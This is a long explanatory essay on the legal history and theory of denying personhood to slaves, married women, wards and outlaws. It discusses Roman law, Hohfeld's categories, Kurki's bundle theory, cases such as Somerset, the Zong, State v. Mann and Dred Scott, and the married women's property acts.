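# Denial of legal personhood to slaves, wives and other groups in societies with the rule of law

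## Legal persons, legal things and the rule of law

A legal person is a being or body to which a legal system attaches rights, duties and powers, such as the power to own property, make contracts and sue. Today every human being is a legal person from birth, as are companies, universities and states, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights declares everyone's right to "recognition everywhere as a person before the law". Earlier legal systems denied slaves, married women, wards under guardianship and outlaws some or nearly all of what legal personhood now includes.

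Much of the denial of legal personhood happened in societies whose courts worked well. Judges in ancient Rome and in the American South before the Civil War enforced debts, protected titles to land and divided inheritances by known rules, and they upheld the sale of human beings under the same rules. A scrupulous judge in such a system would have reached the same result, so corruption or laziness does not explain these rulings.

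### Persons, things and actions

The categories these judges worked with go back to Gaius, a Roman jurist who wrote an introductory textbook, the *Institutes*, around 160 AD. He wrote that the whole of the law "relates either to persons, or to things, or to actions" (*Gai Institutiones*, translated by Poste, 1904). The law of things was roughly what lawyers now call property law, and actions were the means of getting redress, from lawsuits to self-help.

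In *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, the Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki thinks later readers mistook this teaching plan for a classification of everything that exists, with slaves among the things. Gaius does list a slave among tangible things, beside land, clothing, gold and silver. But he also opens the law of persons, which dealt with statuses such as slavery, by dividing human beings into free people and slaves.

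Rome had many other legal statuses. Slaves whose masters freed them informally became "Latins", who were free but could neither make a will nor inherit directly under one. A Latin could earn full citizenship by building a ship that held 10,000 measures of corn and supplying Rome with it for six years, or by running a mill in the city for three. Freed slaves with a record of serious punishment had a lower status and could never become citizens. Roman law granted legal advantages piece by piece, often in return for something the state wanted.

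The strict division between persons and things came some fourteen centuries later. French and German scholars of the Renaissance, looking for a system in the Roman texts, turned "person" into a technical term, and the German scholar Hermann Vultejus seems to have been the first to claim that slaves were not persons. Kant and Hegel built the division into their philosophy. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, carried it into English legal thought in the nineteenth century, though he still counted slaves as persons.

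### Claims, duties, powers and immunities

Part of the trouble is that lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, separated them into four positions, each of which implies a matching position in somebody else. The first three examples below closely follow his own, and the last is a simple illustration of the fourth position.

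| Position | What the other party has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | A landowner has a claim that her neighbour keep off her land, and the neighbour has a duty to keep off. |
| Privilege | No-right | She may walk on the land herself, and the neighbour has no claim that she stay away. |
| Power | Liability | The owner of a watch can make it someone else's by selling it or giving it away. |
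| Immunity | Disability | The neighbour cannot sell her house. If he signs a deed for it, nothing changes. |

A claim concerns what other people must do. Powers and immunities concern who can change the legal position itself, and slavery rested mainly on those. A slave's owner had the power to sell her, and she had no immunity against the sale. She had no legal capacity either, in the sense of a power to change her own legal position by contracting, selling or making a will. (Civil lawyers often use "legal capacity" for the mere ability to hold rights, which even a newborn has.)

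Legislators could therefore give slaves new claims without abolishing slavery. By the time Gaius wrote, the emperor Antoninus had made a master who killed his own slave as punishable as one who killed another man's. He had also ordered magistrates to make an owner sell his slaves if intolerable cruelty was proved, which left them enslaved under a new owner. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 likewise set a fine of £700 for wilfully murdering a slave, but still let owners sell their slaves.

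### Two accounts of what a legal person is

The older view, which most lawyers still learn, is that a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties. Kurki (2023) distinguishes several versions of this view in *Legal Personhood*. Some require a legal person to hold a right or a duty, some require both, and the version dominant in continental Europe requires only the capacity to hold them.

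Kurki's alternative, the bundle theory, treats personhood as lawyers treat ownership, as a cluster of separate entitlements that usually occur together. Legislators or courts can grant or withhold these entitlements, which he calls incidents, one at a time. The passive incidents require no action by their holder. They include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, standing (the right to bring a claim before a court in one's own name) and recognition as the victim of a crime. The active incidents are the competence to manage the passive ones without a representative, for example by making contracts, and responsibility for one's own wrongs. No single incident is necessary for personhood, though the ordinary kinds of person hold nearly all of them.

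An infant cannot bear duties in any real sense, so if the older view requires a person to have both rights and duties, infants are not persons, which almost nobody accepts. If it requires only rights, an infant's status depends on what a right is. Under the will theory, a right-holder is someone who can choose to enforce or waive another's duty, so infants have no rights. Under the interest theory, a right-holder is anyone whose interests another's duty serves. Infants then have rights, but so do slaves protected by a murder statute and animals protected by welfare laws, whom lawyers who hold the older view call non-persons. Under the bundle theory, an infant has the passive incidents of legal personhood but lacks the active ones, so a guardian acts in the infant's name.

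A company easily fits the older view, since it holds rights and owes duties. It also fits the bundle theory, though oddly it owns things itself while shareholders own it, or at least own its stock. Something can evidently be property in one relation and a person in another.

The hardest case is a slave whom the state could put on trial for a crime. On the loosest version of the older view, anyone who bears a legal duty is a person, so the defendant is a person, contrary to how nearly everyone classifies slaves. On the capacity version, she is not a person because she could not make an enforceable contract. That leaves her trial unexplained, along with the right of slaves in the antebellum United States to appeal a conviction. On Kurki's account, she was property for most purposes and a person for the purposes of criminal law. She had to answer for her acts, which is the burdensome part of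 active personhood, but had hardly any of the protections that an infant enjoys.

Kurki acknowledges some of the theory's difficulties himself. The edges of a cluster are fuzzy, and one must explain how a being can hold rights without being a person. Raffael Fasel raises a harder objection in *Shaving Ockham*, arguing that most cases can be explained far more simply by equating personhood with holding *fundamental* rights, meaning strong protections of basic interests that their holder or a representative can enforce in court. Infants have such rights, companies in many countries have some of them, and slaves had none. Fasel also doubts that there is a single bundle, and suggests that private law and public law may use different notions of a person.

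His simpler test works well for identifying who was fully inside legal personhood and who was fully outside it. But he expressly sets duties aside, and a slave's trial concerns duties. A test of that kind also misses much of what separated a Roman Latin from a citizen, or a wife from a widow. The list of incidents is more useful for the history of exclusion because people often lost or gained one power at a time, whether or not the list amounts to a theory of what persons are.

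### What the rule of law requires

Both accounts describe who was excluded from legal personhood. Whether a legal order can exclude people in this way and still have the rule of law depends on how demanding a definition one uses.

In its narrow sense, the rule of law means that courts predictably apply public, general rules, whatever those rules contain. Joseph Raz was the best-known defender of this narrow sense. *Lost Virtue* (2018), a post on the blog Double Aspect by a lawyer who shares Raz's view, summarizes him as holding that the rule of law is not the rule of good law and that its demands on public power are formal and procedural. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Raz at first saw the rule of law as "essentially a negative value", a guard against dangers that law itself creates, and later revised that account. In its broader sense, the rule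 of law also requires the rules to secure equal basic rights for everyone who lives under them.

Slavery can satisfy the narrow conditions of the rule of law. Legislators can publish in advance a rule that the child of a slave is a slave, or a rule about who bears the loss if a slave dies before delivery to the buyer, and judges can apply either rule impartially. Such rules are incompatible with the broader sense, however they are drafted, because owning people denies them equal rights.

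Whether slavery fits even the narrow sense of the rule of law depends on whose position one considers. A buyer could plan around the law of slavery, but the slave lived under her master's will, which no one published in advance and which could change at any time. If the rule of law protects against every kind of arbitrary power, she did not have it, even if equality is not part of the definition. Defenders of the narrow sense can answer that their ideal governs officials, and that parents and employers hold discretionary power too. This answer is consistent, but giving it means conceding that the law was predictable only for people whose property, contracts and bodies the courts protected.

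Some go further and say that an order that enforced slavery does not deserve to be called law, or the rule of law. The philosopher J. M. Bernstein expresses the worry behind this view in *Rule of Law* when he asks how legality can be an ideal at all if it "so easily consorts with injustice". John Finnis, a natural lawyer (one who holds that law and justice cannot be fully separated), makes a related argument about the judges in the Dred Scott case, in which the United States Supreme Court held that Black Africans and their descendants could never become citizens. Finnis, whom Kurki quotes at length, thinks the judges should have started, like the Romans, from the principle that law exists for the sake of persons, and should have read the constitution in the light of a just account of who persons are.

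The Roman source for the principle that law exists for the sake of persons also accepted slavery. The emperor Justinian's sixth-century *Institutes*, in *Book I. Of Persons*, refer to the persons "for whose sake the law was made", and the next sentence divides them into free people and slaves. Justinian's lawyers could hold that law serves persons, count slaves among those persons, and still leave them enslaved. The principle therefore counts against slavery only if one adds that persons are equal.

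Natural lawyers also face what David Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, calls the puzzle of unjust law. They accept that social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, largely determine what the law is, and legislatures have enacted terrible things. Ronald Dworkin, who treated legal rights as a branch of political rights, wrote in a manuscript that it would be counterintuitive to deny that most subjects of most communities in history had a moral duty to obey their laws. If even he hesitated to write off the legal past, withholding the name seems harder to defend. Withholding it also doesn't change what the courts did. Even if a slaveholding state lacked the rule of law in the sense that matters most, we still need a term for the fact that its courts honoured contracts and titles year after year. The narrow sense supplies that term, and we need it to state the puzzle about those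 courts.

### Four forms of exclusion

The people whom such legal systems left unprotected had quite different legal positions. Asking who held legal powers, as Hohfeld did, helps to distinguish them.

Under ownership, another person has the power to sell, use and command the excluded person for his own benefit. Slavery is the standard case. Courts pay close attention to the slave, but as the object of other people's dealings, so someone who steals a slave is liable to the owner.

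In a merger, the excluded person's legal identity becomes part of someone else's. Coverture, the common-law rule for married women, relied on the legal fiction that husband and wife were one person, and for many purposes that person was the husband. Nobody could sell a wife as a chattel, but she had no separate legal identity and so could not make contracts.

Guardianship keeps the legal identities of guardian and ward separate. On Kurki's analysis, the ward's rights and duties are like an account in the ward's name, which the guardian is supposed to manage for the ward's benefit. The ward keeps the passive incidents of legal personhood but loses the active ones. Only the guardian's duty of loyalty distinguishes guardianship from ownership, and it protects the ward only to the extent that someone is likely to enforce it.

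Expulsion gives nobody power over the excluded person and leaves nobody with duties towards him. Outlaws in medieval England and Sweden lost the rights of persons without becoming property. Kurki contrasts them with slaves, saying that a court would neither have forbidden nor enforced the sale of an outlaw, and that no one could steal him because he had no owner. Kurki sees some resemblance to undocumented migrants today, who are nobody's property but lack, in practice if not always in law, most of the rights of lawful residents.

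A person could pass from one form of restricted legal status to another. The lowest class of Roman freedmen, those with a record of punishment, had to live more than a hundred miles from Rome. Gaius reports that if one of them broke this rule, the authorities sold him and his goods on condition that he serve outside the same limit and never be freed. If a master freed him anyway, he became a slave of the Roman people.

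## How slave law treated people as both property and persons

Slavery is the best-documented way of denying people legal personhood, because slaves were valuable and their owners, buyers, lenders and insurers often went to court over them. A judge might treat a slave as an asset in one case and sentence the same person for a crime in another.

### What slaves could not do

In the American South a slave could not own property, make an enforceable contract or testify against a white person, and could sue only for freedom. Slave marriages had no legal effect. A slave woman's children were slaves from birth and belonged to her owner. Francis Hargrave, arguing for the slave James Somerset before the King's Bench in *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), objected to defining slavery as service for life in return for bare necessities. He said this definition left out the master's power over the slave's body,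 his right to whatever the slave earned, and his power to sell the slave and all the slave's descendants to anyone.

These incapacities made slaves more useful as assets. A wife with legal rights could have objected when an owner sold her husband, and a slave's creditors would have competed with the owner's. Without these complications, owners could sell, mortgage, insure and hire out slaves, or leave them to their heirs. A 1732 act of Parliament let creditors seize slaves in the colonies for their owners' debts. In *Somerset*, the master's lawyers cited a statute of this kind as proof that English law already accepted slavery.

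### Rome, the French colonies and the American South

Roman slaves could not own anything, but masters commonly let a slave run a fund called a *peculium*, which might hold money, a workshop or even other slaves. Someone who sold goods to the slave on credit could sue the master for payment, up to the value of the fund. This limit made slaves useful as managers, because a master could risk a fixed sum in a business and stay out of its daily affairs, much as a shareholder does today. Many slaves bought their freedom with the *peculium*, although the money already belonged to the master.

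If a Roman citizen formally freed a slave over thirty, the slave normally became a citizen too. Roman slavery was severe, but it offered a fairly broad route to freedom.

The Code Noir, Louis XIV's 1685 edict for the French Caribbean, combined features of property and personhood differently. It let slaves marry in church if their owner agreed, and forbade owners to marry them off against their will. Creditors could not sell a husband, wife and young children separately if one master owned them all. Owners had to provide set rations, and slaves who did not get them could complain to the king's prosecutor. But the edict also classed slaves as movable goods and prescribed death for a third escape lasting a month. Colonial courts seldom enforced the protections.

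| | Rome | Code Noir, 1685 | American South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | None, but often a *peculium* | None, though owners could allow a *peculium* | None |
| Marriage | No legal effect | Valid with the owner's consent | No legal effect |
| Testimony | Usually under torture | Only as a guide to other evidence | Not against white people |
| After formal release | Usually citizenship | On paper, the rights of people born free | Restricted rights, and in some states a duty to leave |

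Southern legislators also made it difficult to free slaves. Owners could sell slaves at will but needed official permission to free them. The report of *Bryan v. Wadsworth*, a North Carolina case of 1835, mentions bonds that described the plaintiff as a slave whom the owner "is permitted to emancipate". From 1806, Virginia required most newly freed people to leave the state within a year.

### The insurance claim for the *Zong*

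In 1781 the slave ship *Zong* was sailing from West Africa to Jamaica. According to the law report of *Gregson v Gilbert* (1783), the captain mistook Jamaica for Hispaniola and sailed past it. By the time the crew noticed, they were a month's voyage away with one day's water left. The owners said that 60 slaves had died of thirst and 40 had thrown themselves into the sea, and that the crew had thrown another 150 overboard to save the rest. The owners claimed the value of those 150 from their insurers, and a jury found for the owners.

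The insurers asked for a new trial. Their lawyers said the ship still had three butts of good water when the killing began, and that the crew threw more people overboard after rain had supplied enough water for eleven days. They suggested that the captain expected poor prices in Jamaica and wanted the insurers to bear the loss. The owners' lawyers denied this and relied on the law of cargo. They argued that since courts had decided, "whether wisely or unwisely", that human beings could be property, the crew had thrown some goods overboard to save the others.

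Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, and his two colleagues ordered a new trial. The owners had pleaded that a leaky ship caused the delay, but the evidence did not show this. Mansfield also thought that any killing that might have happened after the rain was unnecessary. According to another record of the hearing, he said the jury had no doubt, "tho' it shocks one very much", that the case was the same as if the crew had thrown horses overboard.

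The case was about who would pay for the victims' deaths, and nobody was on trial for killing them. The insurers' argument about necessity did not concede the victims' humanity, because a merchant would also have had to show that he needed to throw his barrels into the sea.

In 1790 and 1794 Parliament barred owners from recovering insurance money for slaves who died of ill-treatment or whom a crew threw overboard. The reporter of *Gregson* thought the case had probably prompted these statutes. The statutes removed a motive for murder but gave slaves no rights of their own.

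### Whether slavery needs a statute

Mansfield decided *Somerset* eleven years before the *Zong* hearing. Charles Stewart had brought James Somerset to England from Virginia. When Somerset left him, Stewart had him held on a ship in the Thames, intending to sell him in Jamaica. Somerset's godparents applied for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify a detention before a court.

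Mansfield tried hard to avoid a ruling. He urged the parties to settle and suggested that merchants worried about their property go to Parliament. He also calculated that, at £50 each, freeing the 14,000 or 15,000 slaves then thought to be in England would cost their owners more than £700,000. He did not object to the trade itself and said that a contract for the sale of a slave "is good here". But Stewart was asking the court to approve force against the slave himself.

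Stewart did not settle, and Mansfield held that slavery was "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law". Positive law is law that an authority has laid down, as opposed to principles a judge can find by moral reasoning. Mansfield knew of no English law that allowed what Stewart had done, so he released Somerset.

Most historians now read the decision narrowly, as stopping masters from forcing slaves out of England but leaving slavery in the colonies untouched. The principle offered slaves in the colonies little hope, since colonial legislatures had enacted plenty of slave law. It mattered in practice mainly when no statute covered the case. A judge then had to decide whether the master had to show a law giving him the power he claimed, or the slave had to show a law taking it away.

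North Carolina's judges answered this question both ways within six years. In *State v. Reed* (1823), a case about the killing of a slave, one judge rejected the argument that masters held the power of life and death over slaves because no statute protected them. He challenged the other side to show him the law that put a slave's life at his master's disposal. He said the absolute power of Roman masters was irrelevant, since North Carolina had not taken its law from Rome.

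*State v. Mann* (1829) reached the opposite result. John Mann had hired a slave called Lydia from her owner, Elizabeth Jones. Jonathan Murray's *State v. Mann* recounts that Mann whipped her for a minor offence and, when she tried to escape, shot and seriously wounded her. A jury convicted him of assault, but Judge Thomas Ruffin reversed the conviction. He held that someone who hires a slave temporarily has the owner's authority, and that an owner's authority is complete unless a statute limits it.

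The prosecution had compared Mann to parents, tutors and masters of apprentices, who could use only moderate force. Ruffin replied that their power exists for the good of the child or pupil, while slavery exists for the master's profit. He argued that nobody would willingly work for life so that another could enjoy the results, so a slave had to believe that there was no appeal from her master. If courts began to judge which punishments were excessive, that belief would collapse. "The power of the master must be absolute," he wrote, "to render the submission of the slave perfect." He said he felt the harshness of this as deeply as any man, and that every person must reject it as a moral principle.

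Ruffin's argument is unusually frank, but it is weaker than he thought. North Carolina already punished the murder of slaves, and slavery had survived there. He also relied on the owner's financial interest in keeping slaves in good condition, which hardly restrained Mann, who had only hired Lydia. Ruffin left Lydia's owner, Jones, free to recover from Mann for any lasting damage to her value, but Lydia herself could recover nothing.

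Ruffin himself took an active part in the slave industry, as an Advisory Commission on Portraits noted in its *Report and Recommendation to the Supreme Court of North Carolina* (2020). The commission also recorded the traditional reason for honouring him, that his court's decisions ended decades of economic stagnation in the state.

### A person for the purpose of punishment

James Madison had described the law of slavery more gently in 1788. In *Federalist* No. 54, a newspaper essay urging Americans to ratify the new constitution, he defended the clause that counted three-fifths of the slaves when dividing seats in Congress among the states. Speaking through an imaginary Southerner, he said the law gave slaves a "mixed character of persons and of property". It treated them as property, he said, by letting an owner sell, confine and beat them, and as persons by punishing their violence against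 others and protecting their lives and limbs, even against their master.

*Mann* shows that the law could leave slaves with no protection against bodily injury by their masters. The three-fifths clause did nothing for the slaves it counted, since it gave extra seats in Congress to states where they could not vote.

A federal court considered the other half of Madison's argument, slaves' liability to punishment, in *United States v. Amy* (1859). Amy, a slave of Samuel Hairston in Virginia, had stolen a letter from a post office. The statute prescribed two to ten years in prison for "any person" who did so. Hairston's lawyer, John Howard, argued that a slave was a thing, not a person.

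Howard deliberately took the point to absurd lengths. He argued that a slave could not pay a fine because she owned nothing, and could not lose her liberty because she had none. Since the constitution guaranteed a jury of one's peers, a slave's jury would have to consist of twelve slaves. He also argued from *Somerset* that if slavery existed only by positive law, then the statutes of the slave states alone defined a slave's status, and they made her a chattel. Finally, he argued that imprisoning Amy would take Hairston's property for public use without compensation, whereas Virginia paid owners when it hanged or deported their slaves. He proposed instead whipping her and sending her "about her business".

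The prosecutor replied that he could prove Amy was a person most plainly by asking the judges to look at her.

Roger Taney, the chief justice of the United States, who was sitting with the trial judge, upheld the conviction. He noted that the constitution called slaves "persons" in the clauses that protected the slave trade and the return of fugitives. If the statute did not cover slaves, a criminal could train one to rob the mails, and the law would not let her testify against him. Taney concluded that a slave was subject to her owner's rights as property but had to obey the law as a person. The constitution did not entitle Hairston to compensation, because the government was punishing a person and not using his property. It would have had to pay him if it had taken a slave to drive wagons in wartime.

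The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy* describes this double status as one in which enslaved people had legal obligations but only slaveholders had legal rights. In *Somerset*, Hargrave had argued that a man liable to all the penalties of English law had a right to its protection in return. Taney held enslaved people liable to the law's penalties without giving them its protection.

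### Nonpersons, or persons with burdens

Howard and Taney represent the two obvious ways to classify slaves. John Austin knew the same dispute from continental jurists. Kurki reports that many of them counted someone as a person only if that person's condition included some rights, which excluded anyone whose condition was "purely onerous". On that definition, a human being with only duties is a thing. Austin rejected this definition and counted slaves as persons.

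Howard's version is consistent, but courts that tried and hanged slaves were not treating them as things. Calling slaves persons with burdens fits the criminal cases much better. That description still needs qualifying, because the law also protected slaves in some ways: killing a slave could be murder, and the Code Noir gave slaves a right to food, at least in law.

The law therefore seems to have treated slaves as persons when doing so served someone else. It allowed courts to prosecute them for crimes and gave Southern states more seats in Congress. The clearest exception was the suit for freedom, which a slave could bring for her own sake.

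### Freedom suits

Freedom suits were paradoxical because a slave could not sue, but the court had to hear the case to decide whether the claimant was a slave. Roman law originally dealt with this by having a free citizen sue on the claimant's behalf. Many American states let the claimant sue directly, usually for assault. The owner would answer that he had only restrained his own slave, and the court then had to decide whether she was one.

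Claimants could win by showing that they descended from a free woman, that an owner had freed them, or that they had lived on free soil. Hargrave cited a Paris case of 1759 in which a servant decided after ten years to leave France. His master got a court order for his arrest, whereas Stewart had carried Somerset off by force. The servant sued from prison and won his freedom. After *Somerset*, slaves in the American colonies brought suits based on Mansfield's ruling. A Maryland case of 1799 depended on whether a woman named Ann Joice had become free simply by being in England.

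Freedom suits released individuals but left slavery in place. A claimant argued that she had been wrongly classed as a slave, and in doing so accepted that others were rightly classed as slaves. Courts could also close this route to freedom without a new statute. Missouri's courts had for decades freed slaves whose owners had taken them to live on free soil, but in 1852 the state's supreme court abandoned that rule when it ruled against Dred Scott, explaining that times had changed since the earlier decisions.

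### *Dred Scott* and the protection of owners

Scott belonged to an army surgeon, John Emerson, who took him in 1834 from Missouri to Illinois, a free state, and two years later to Fort Snelling, in territory where Congress had prohibited slavery. There Scott married Harriet, whom Emerson had bought at the fort, and in 1838 Emerson brought them back to Missouri. Scott won his first freedom suit at trial but lost it on appeal. He then sued his new owner, Sandford, in federal court, accusing him of assaulting Scott, his wife and their two daughters. Sandford pleaded that he had "gently laid his hands" on his lawful property. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in the 1850s as *Dred Scott v. Sandford*.

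Scott could bring this suit in a federal court only if he and Sandford were citizens of different states. Taney, writing for the court in 1857, held that no descendant of African slaves, even one born free, could be a citizen under the constitution. He based this on what he took to be the universal opinion of the founding period, that Black people "had no rights which the white man was bound to respect". In his view, a later change in public opinion could not alter the constitution's meaning, and states could give Black residents whatever rights they liked within their own borders but could not make them citizens of the United States.

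Justice Benjamin Curtis, one of two dissenters, corrected an important error in Taney's history by showing that free Black men could vote in five states when the constitution was ratified, and so were among the people who adopted it. He also argued that Emerson's consent to Scott's marriage on free soil had set Scott free, because a lawful marriage creates rights and duties that no slave can have.

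Taney then held that living at Fort Snelling had not freed Scott, because Congress had no power to ban slavery there. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Taney wrote that a law that took away a citizen's property merely because he had brought it into a territory "could hardly be dignified with the name of due process". He added that since the constitution recognised slaves as property, no branch of the federal government could protect that property less than any other kind.

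In Hohfeld's terms, the due process ruling gave owners an immunity. Congress could no longer change an owner's legal position in the territories, so a slave there could not gain freedom by an ordinary federal statute. The citizenship ruling had already closed the federal courts to Scott. The due process ruling was hard to undo because free citizens valued due process as a protection for their own houses and savings. Stronger legal protection for property makes it harder to free people whom the law has classed as property.

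State judges had reasoned the same way. *Bryan v. Wadsworth* cites an earlier North Carolina ruling that even the legislature could not free a slave without the master's assent. The owners' likely losses had also weighed on Mansfield in *Somerset*, though he ruled against them.

Property protection alone did not make slavery permanent, however. The first Congress had renewed a ban on slavery north-west of the Ohio River, and apparently nobody then thought the ban violated due process. Several Northern states had abolished slavery although their courts protected property as firmly as any. Slaves were a much smaller part of Northern wealth, so fewer voters and politicians there had a reason to use property rights to defend slavery. Even where property protection did not prevent abolition, it affected the terms. Pennsylvania's act of 1780 left existing slaves enslaved and required children born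 to slave mothers afterwards to serve their mothers' owners until the age of 28.

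## Married women's loss of legal identity, and why it ended

Free women in England and the American states could own land, make contracts and sue until they married. A single woman had nearly the same economic rights as a man, although she could not vote. She lost most of these rights when she married, and the judges who enforced this loss also protected her father's and husband's property.

The English jurist William Blackstone gave the best-known statement of coverture in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–66). He wrote that a wife did everything under her husband's "cover", which is what the name refers to. Blackstone derived rules from the idea that the couple "are one person in law". For example, a man could not make a contract with his wife because he would be contracting with himself.

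### One woman before and after her wedding

Suppose a seamstress owns some savings, three cows and a field that she rents out. While she is single, she controls all of it. When she marries, the savings and the cows become her husband's outright. According to *Women's Liberation, Household Revolution* (Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi 2021), an economic study of the end of coverture, he can sell them, give them away or leave them to somebody else in his will. If a customer owes her money, it becomes his once he takes steps to collect it. The field stays in her name, but he manages it and keeps the rent. He cannot sell it unless she agrees. Whatever she earns by sewing after the wedding also belongs to him.

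A wife can no longer make contracts on her own account. If a neighbour injures her, she needs her husband's agreement to sue, and she must sue in his name as well as hers. Anyone who sues her must sue him too. If the couple separate, the father keeps the children, whereas an unmarried mother has full parental rights. If the husband dies first, the widow gets her land back, but her savings belong to his estate.

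Criminal courts did not apply the fiction that husband and wife were one person. Like the slave Amy, whom a federal court convicted of stealing a letter, a wife answered for her own crimes while lacking most legal powers in private life. But spouses could not testify for or against each other, mainly, Blackstone thought, because the law treated them as one person. The old law had also let a husband beat his wife moderately. According to Blackstone, judges began to doubt this power under Charles II, though "the lower rank of people" still claimed it. Courts would still let a husband confine his wife for gross misbehaviour.

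Blackstone thought most of these disabilities were intended for the wife's "protection and benefit", much as Roman lawyers had defended guardianship for adult women. But a husband, unlike a guardian, owned most of what he took. He had to support his wife but did not have to account to her for her money.

### Ways round the rule

In practice, English law restricted wives less than Blackstone's summary suggested. According to the National Constitution Center's introduction to Blackstone, his choice among existing principles narrowed what wives could do. Early American legal writers then copied whole sections of his book, and his version passed into state law. In *Woman as a Force in History*, Beard (1946) partly blamed legal education, because students could learn the leading principles from Blackstone in a few months and skip the harder books and the rules of equity that limited coverture.

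Equity, a separate body of rules applied in England by the Court of Chancery, let a father put property in trust for his daughter before she married. The trustees he chose held and managed it for her, so her husband had no claim to it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Married Women's Property Act, New York State*, Americans also used these trusts, which did not necessarily give the daughter any more control. Trusts required lawyers and enough property to justify the legal fees, so they mostly helped wealthy families.

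Some towns had a custom that let wives trade in their own right. In London, a wife who ran a trade in which her husband took no part could make contracts for it and was liable for its debts as if she were single. Pennsylvania adopted a similar rule by statute in 1718 for the wives of men at sea. The custom also helped creditors, who could collect from a woman who otherwise could not legally owe them anything.

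Poorer wives depended on the husband's duty to pay for necessaries. If a wife bought food or clothing on credit, the shopkeeper could recover the price from her husband, but he did not have to pay for anything beyond necessaries. In practice, this duty helped her only as far as local shopkeepers were willing to give her credit. If she obtained a legal separation, for instance because of his adultery, she could receive alimony from his estate.

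### The reforms from 1839 to 1882

The first American statute on married women's property followed a dispute over an unpaid legal bill. Betsy Love, a Chickasaw woman who owned many slaves, had married James Allen, a white man, in a Chickasaw ceremony in the late 1790s. *Betsy Love and the Mississippi Married Women's Property Act of 1839* (Howe, 2005) recounts that a lawyer, John Fisher, sued Allen for $200 in 1831. To collect the money, the sheriff seized an enslaved person called Toney, whom Love had given to her infant daughter. Under common law, Love's slaves would have become Allen's property when he married her. But Mississippi's highest court ruled in 1837 that under Chickasaw custom husband and wife owned their property separately, so Allen's creditor could not take hers.

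Two years later a state senator, T. B. J. Hadley, introduced a bill to protect married women's property and another to protect himself from his creditors. The second passed easily. Legislators voted down the property bill several times before they passed it in February 1839. According to a traditional story, Hadley's wife, who kept a boarding house in the state capital, got it passed by giving short rations to legislators who opposed her. Howe finds no real evidence for this and thinks Love's case, which the legislators would have known, is a better explanation.

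Four of the five sections of Mississippi's act concern slaves. A woman who owned slaves kept them and their children when she married, and her husband's creditors could not take them. But her husband directed their work and received what they produced, and the couple could sell them only by a joint deed. Mississippi began to restore wives' legal personhood by protecting their ownership of other people. Husbands also put their own assets in their wives' names to keep the assets from creditors, according to the notes to Teaching Legal History's *An Act for the Protection and Preservation of the Rights and Property*.

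Mississippi's judges read the statute narrowly. In *Berry v. Bland* (1846) they decided that it was meant to guard a wife "against her own acts", meaning debts she might take on out of affection for her husband or under his influence. Yet in *Sessions v. Bacon* (1852) the Mississippi Supreme Court let a wife mortgage her land and slaves for her husband's debt if both signed. In *Henderson v. Warmack* (1854) the judges explained that a wife's earnings still belonged to her husband, so at common law a slave she bought with them did too.

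New York's legislature went further with the *New York Married Women's Property Act (1848)*, under which a woman's property and the income from it remained hers "as if she were a single female", and neither her husband nor his creditors could take it. An amendment in 1849, *Laws of New York, Chap. 375*, let her transfer that property or leave it by will. In 1860 *An Act Concerning the Rights and Liabilities of Husband and Wife* added whatever she earned by work "on her sole or separate account". This left out much of what wives earned. According to Macmillan's *The American Promise*, a history textbook, money from selling eggs or looking after boarders still went to the husband.

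English wives waited longer for control of their property. In an 1870 Commons debate, Alexander Beresford Hope said that nature and scripture made the husband "lord of his household". Parliament passed a limited statute that year, *An Act to amend the Law relating to the Property* of married women. It let a wife keep her wages and register investments in her own name, though a court could give her husband any investments she had bought with his money without his consent. The *Married Women's Property Act 1882* let a wife acquire, hold and dispose of any property as a single woman could, "without the intervention of any trustee". This gave every wife the protection that a rich father had been able to arrange for his daughter, and let her control the property herself. Some legal disabilities remained. The Irish Statute Book shows that legislators in Ireland were still providing in 1957 that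 a married woman could contract and sue as if she were unmarried.

Legislators changed custody and divorce law in the same period. From 1839 English courts could award a separated mother custody of children under seven, and from 1857 a divorced woman regained the legal status of a single woman.

### Why men might vote to share power

Male legislators elected only by men passed all of these reforms in England and nearly all in the United States, decades before most women could vote. In *Women's Liberation* (2009), the economists Doepke and Tertilt explain what men stood to gain. They argue that a man wants no rights for his own wife but wants them for other men's wives, who will include his daughters and the mothers of his children's future spouses. Because a law has to treat all wives alike, he must weigh one interest against the other.

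In their model each adult's welfare has four parts:

welfare = log(own consumption) + σ × log(spouse's consumption) + δ × log(number of children) + γ × (average welfare of the children)

The model depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that σ is less than 1, so people care more about their own consumption than about their spouse's. The second is that γ is larger for women than for men, so mothers give more weight to how well their children will live. Doepke and Tertilt support the second assumption with studies showing that families spend more on children when women control the money.

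Under patriarchy in the model, the husband makes every decision and gives his wife σ times as much consumption as he takes for himself. In the numerical example σ is 0.66, so he takes about 60% of the total and she gets about 40%. Under the alternative, called empowerment, the couple decide together with equal weight and split consumption equally. A man who votes for empowerment therefore gives up about a tenth of the household's consumption.

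In return, his married daughters will also get half instead of 40%. Where parents do not pay for schooling, this is the only benefit, and it is rarely enough, because he would have to care a great deal about his daughters and very little about his wife. Doepke and Tertilt point out that men had always had daughters, yet wives had few rights for centuries, so something else must have changed.

Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt think men gave wives legal rights in order to raise schooling. Mothers put more weight on their children's welfare than fathers do, so when wives have a say, couples have fewer children and educate each one more. A man could educate his own children without any change in the law, but he would also like his daughters' children to have more schooling than his sons-in-law will choose for them. He wants his children to marry well-educated people too, but other parents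 decide how educated those people will be, and they have no reason to count the benefit to his family. As a result, every family spends too little on education. A law that strengthens all wives raises schooling in the families that his children will marry into.

How much a man values this depends on the return to education, θ, which the model defines as the percentage by which a child's earnings rise for each 1% increase in time spent on education. As θ rises, the gains from other families' schooling grow, while the share of consumption he gives up stays the same. Above some threshold, men vote for wives' rights, if fathers care more than a third as much about their children as mothers do. In the numerical example, θ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 over eight periods. Parents start educating their children in the fourth period, and men vote for wives' rights in the sixth.

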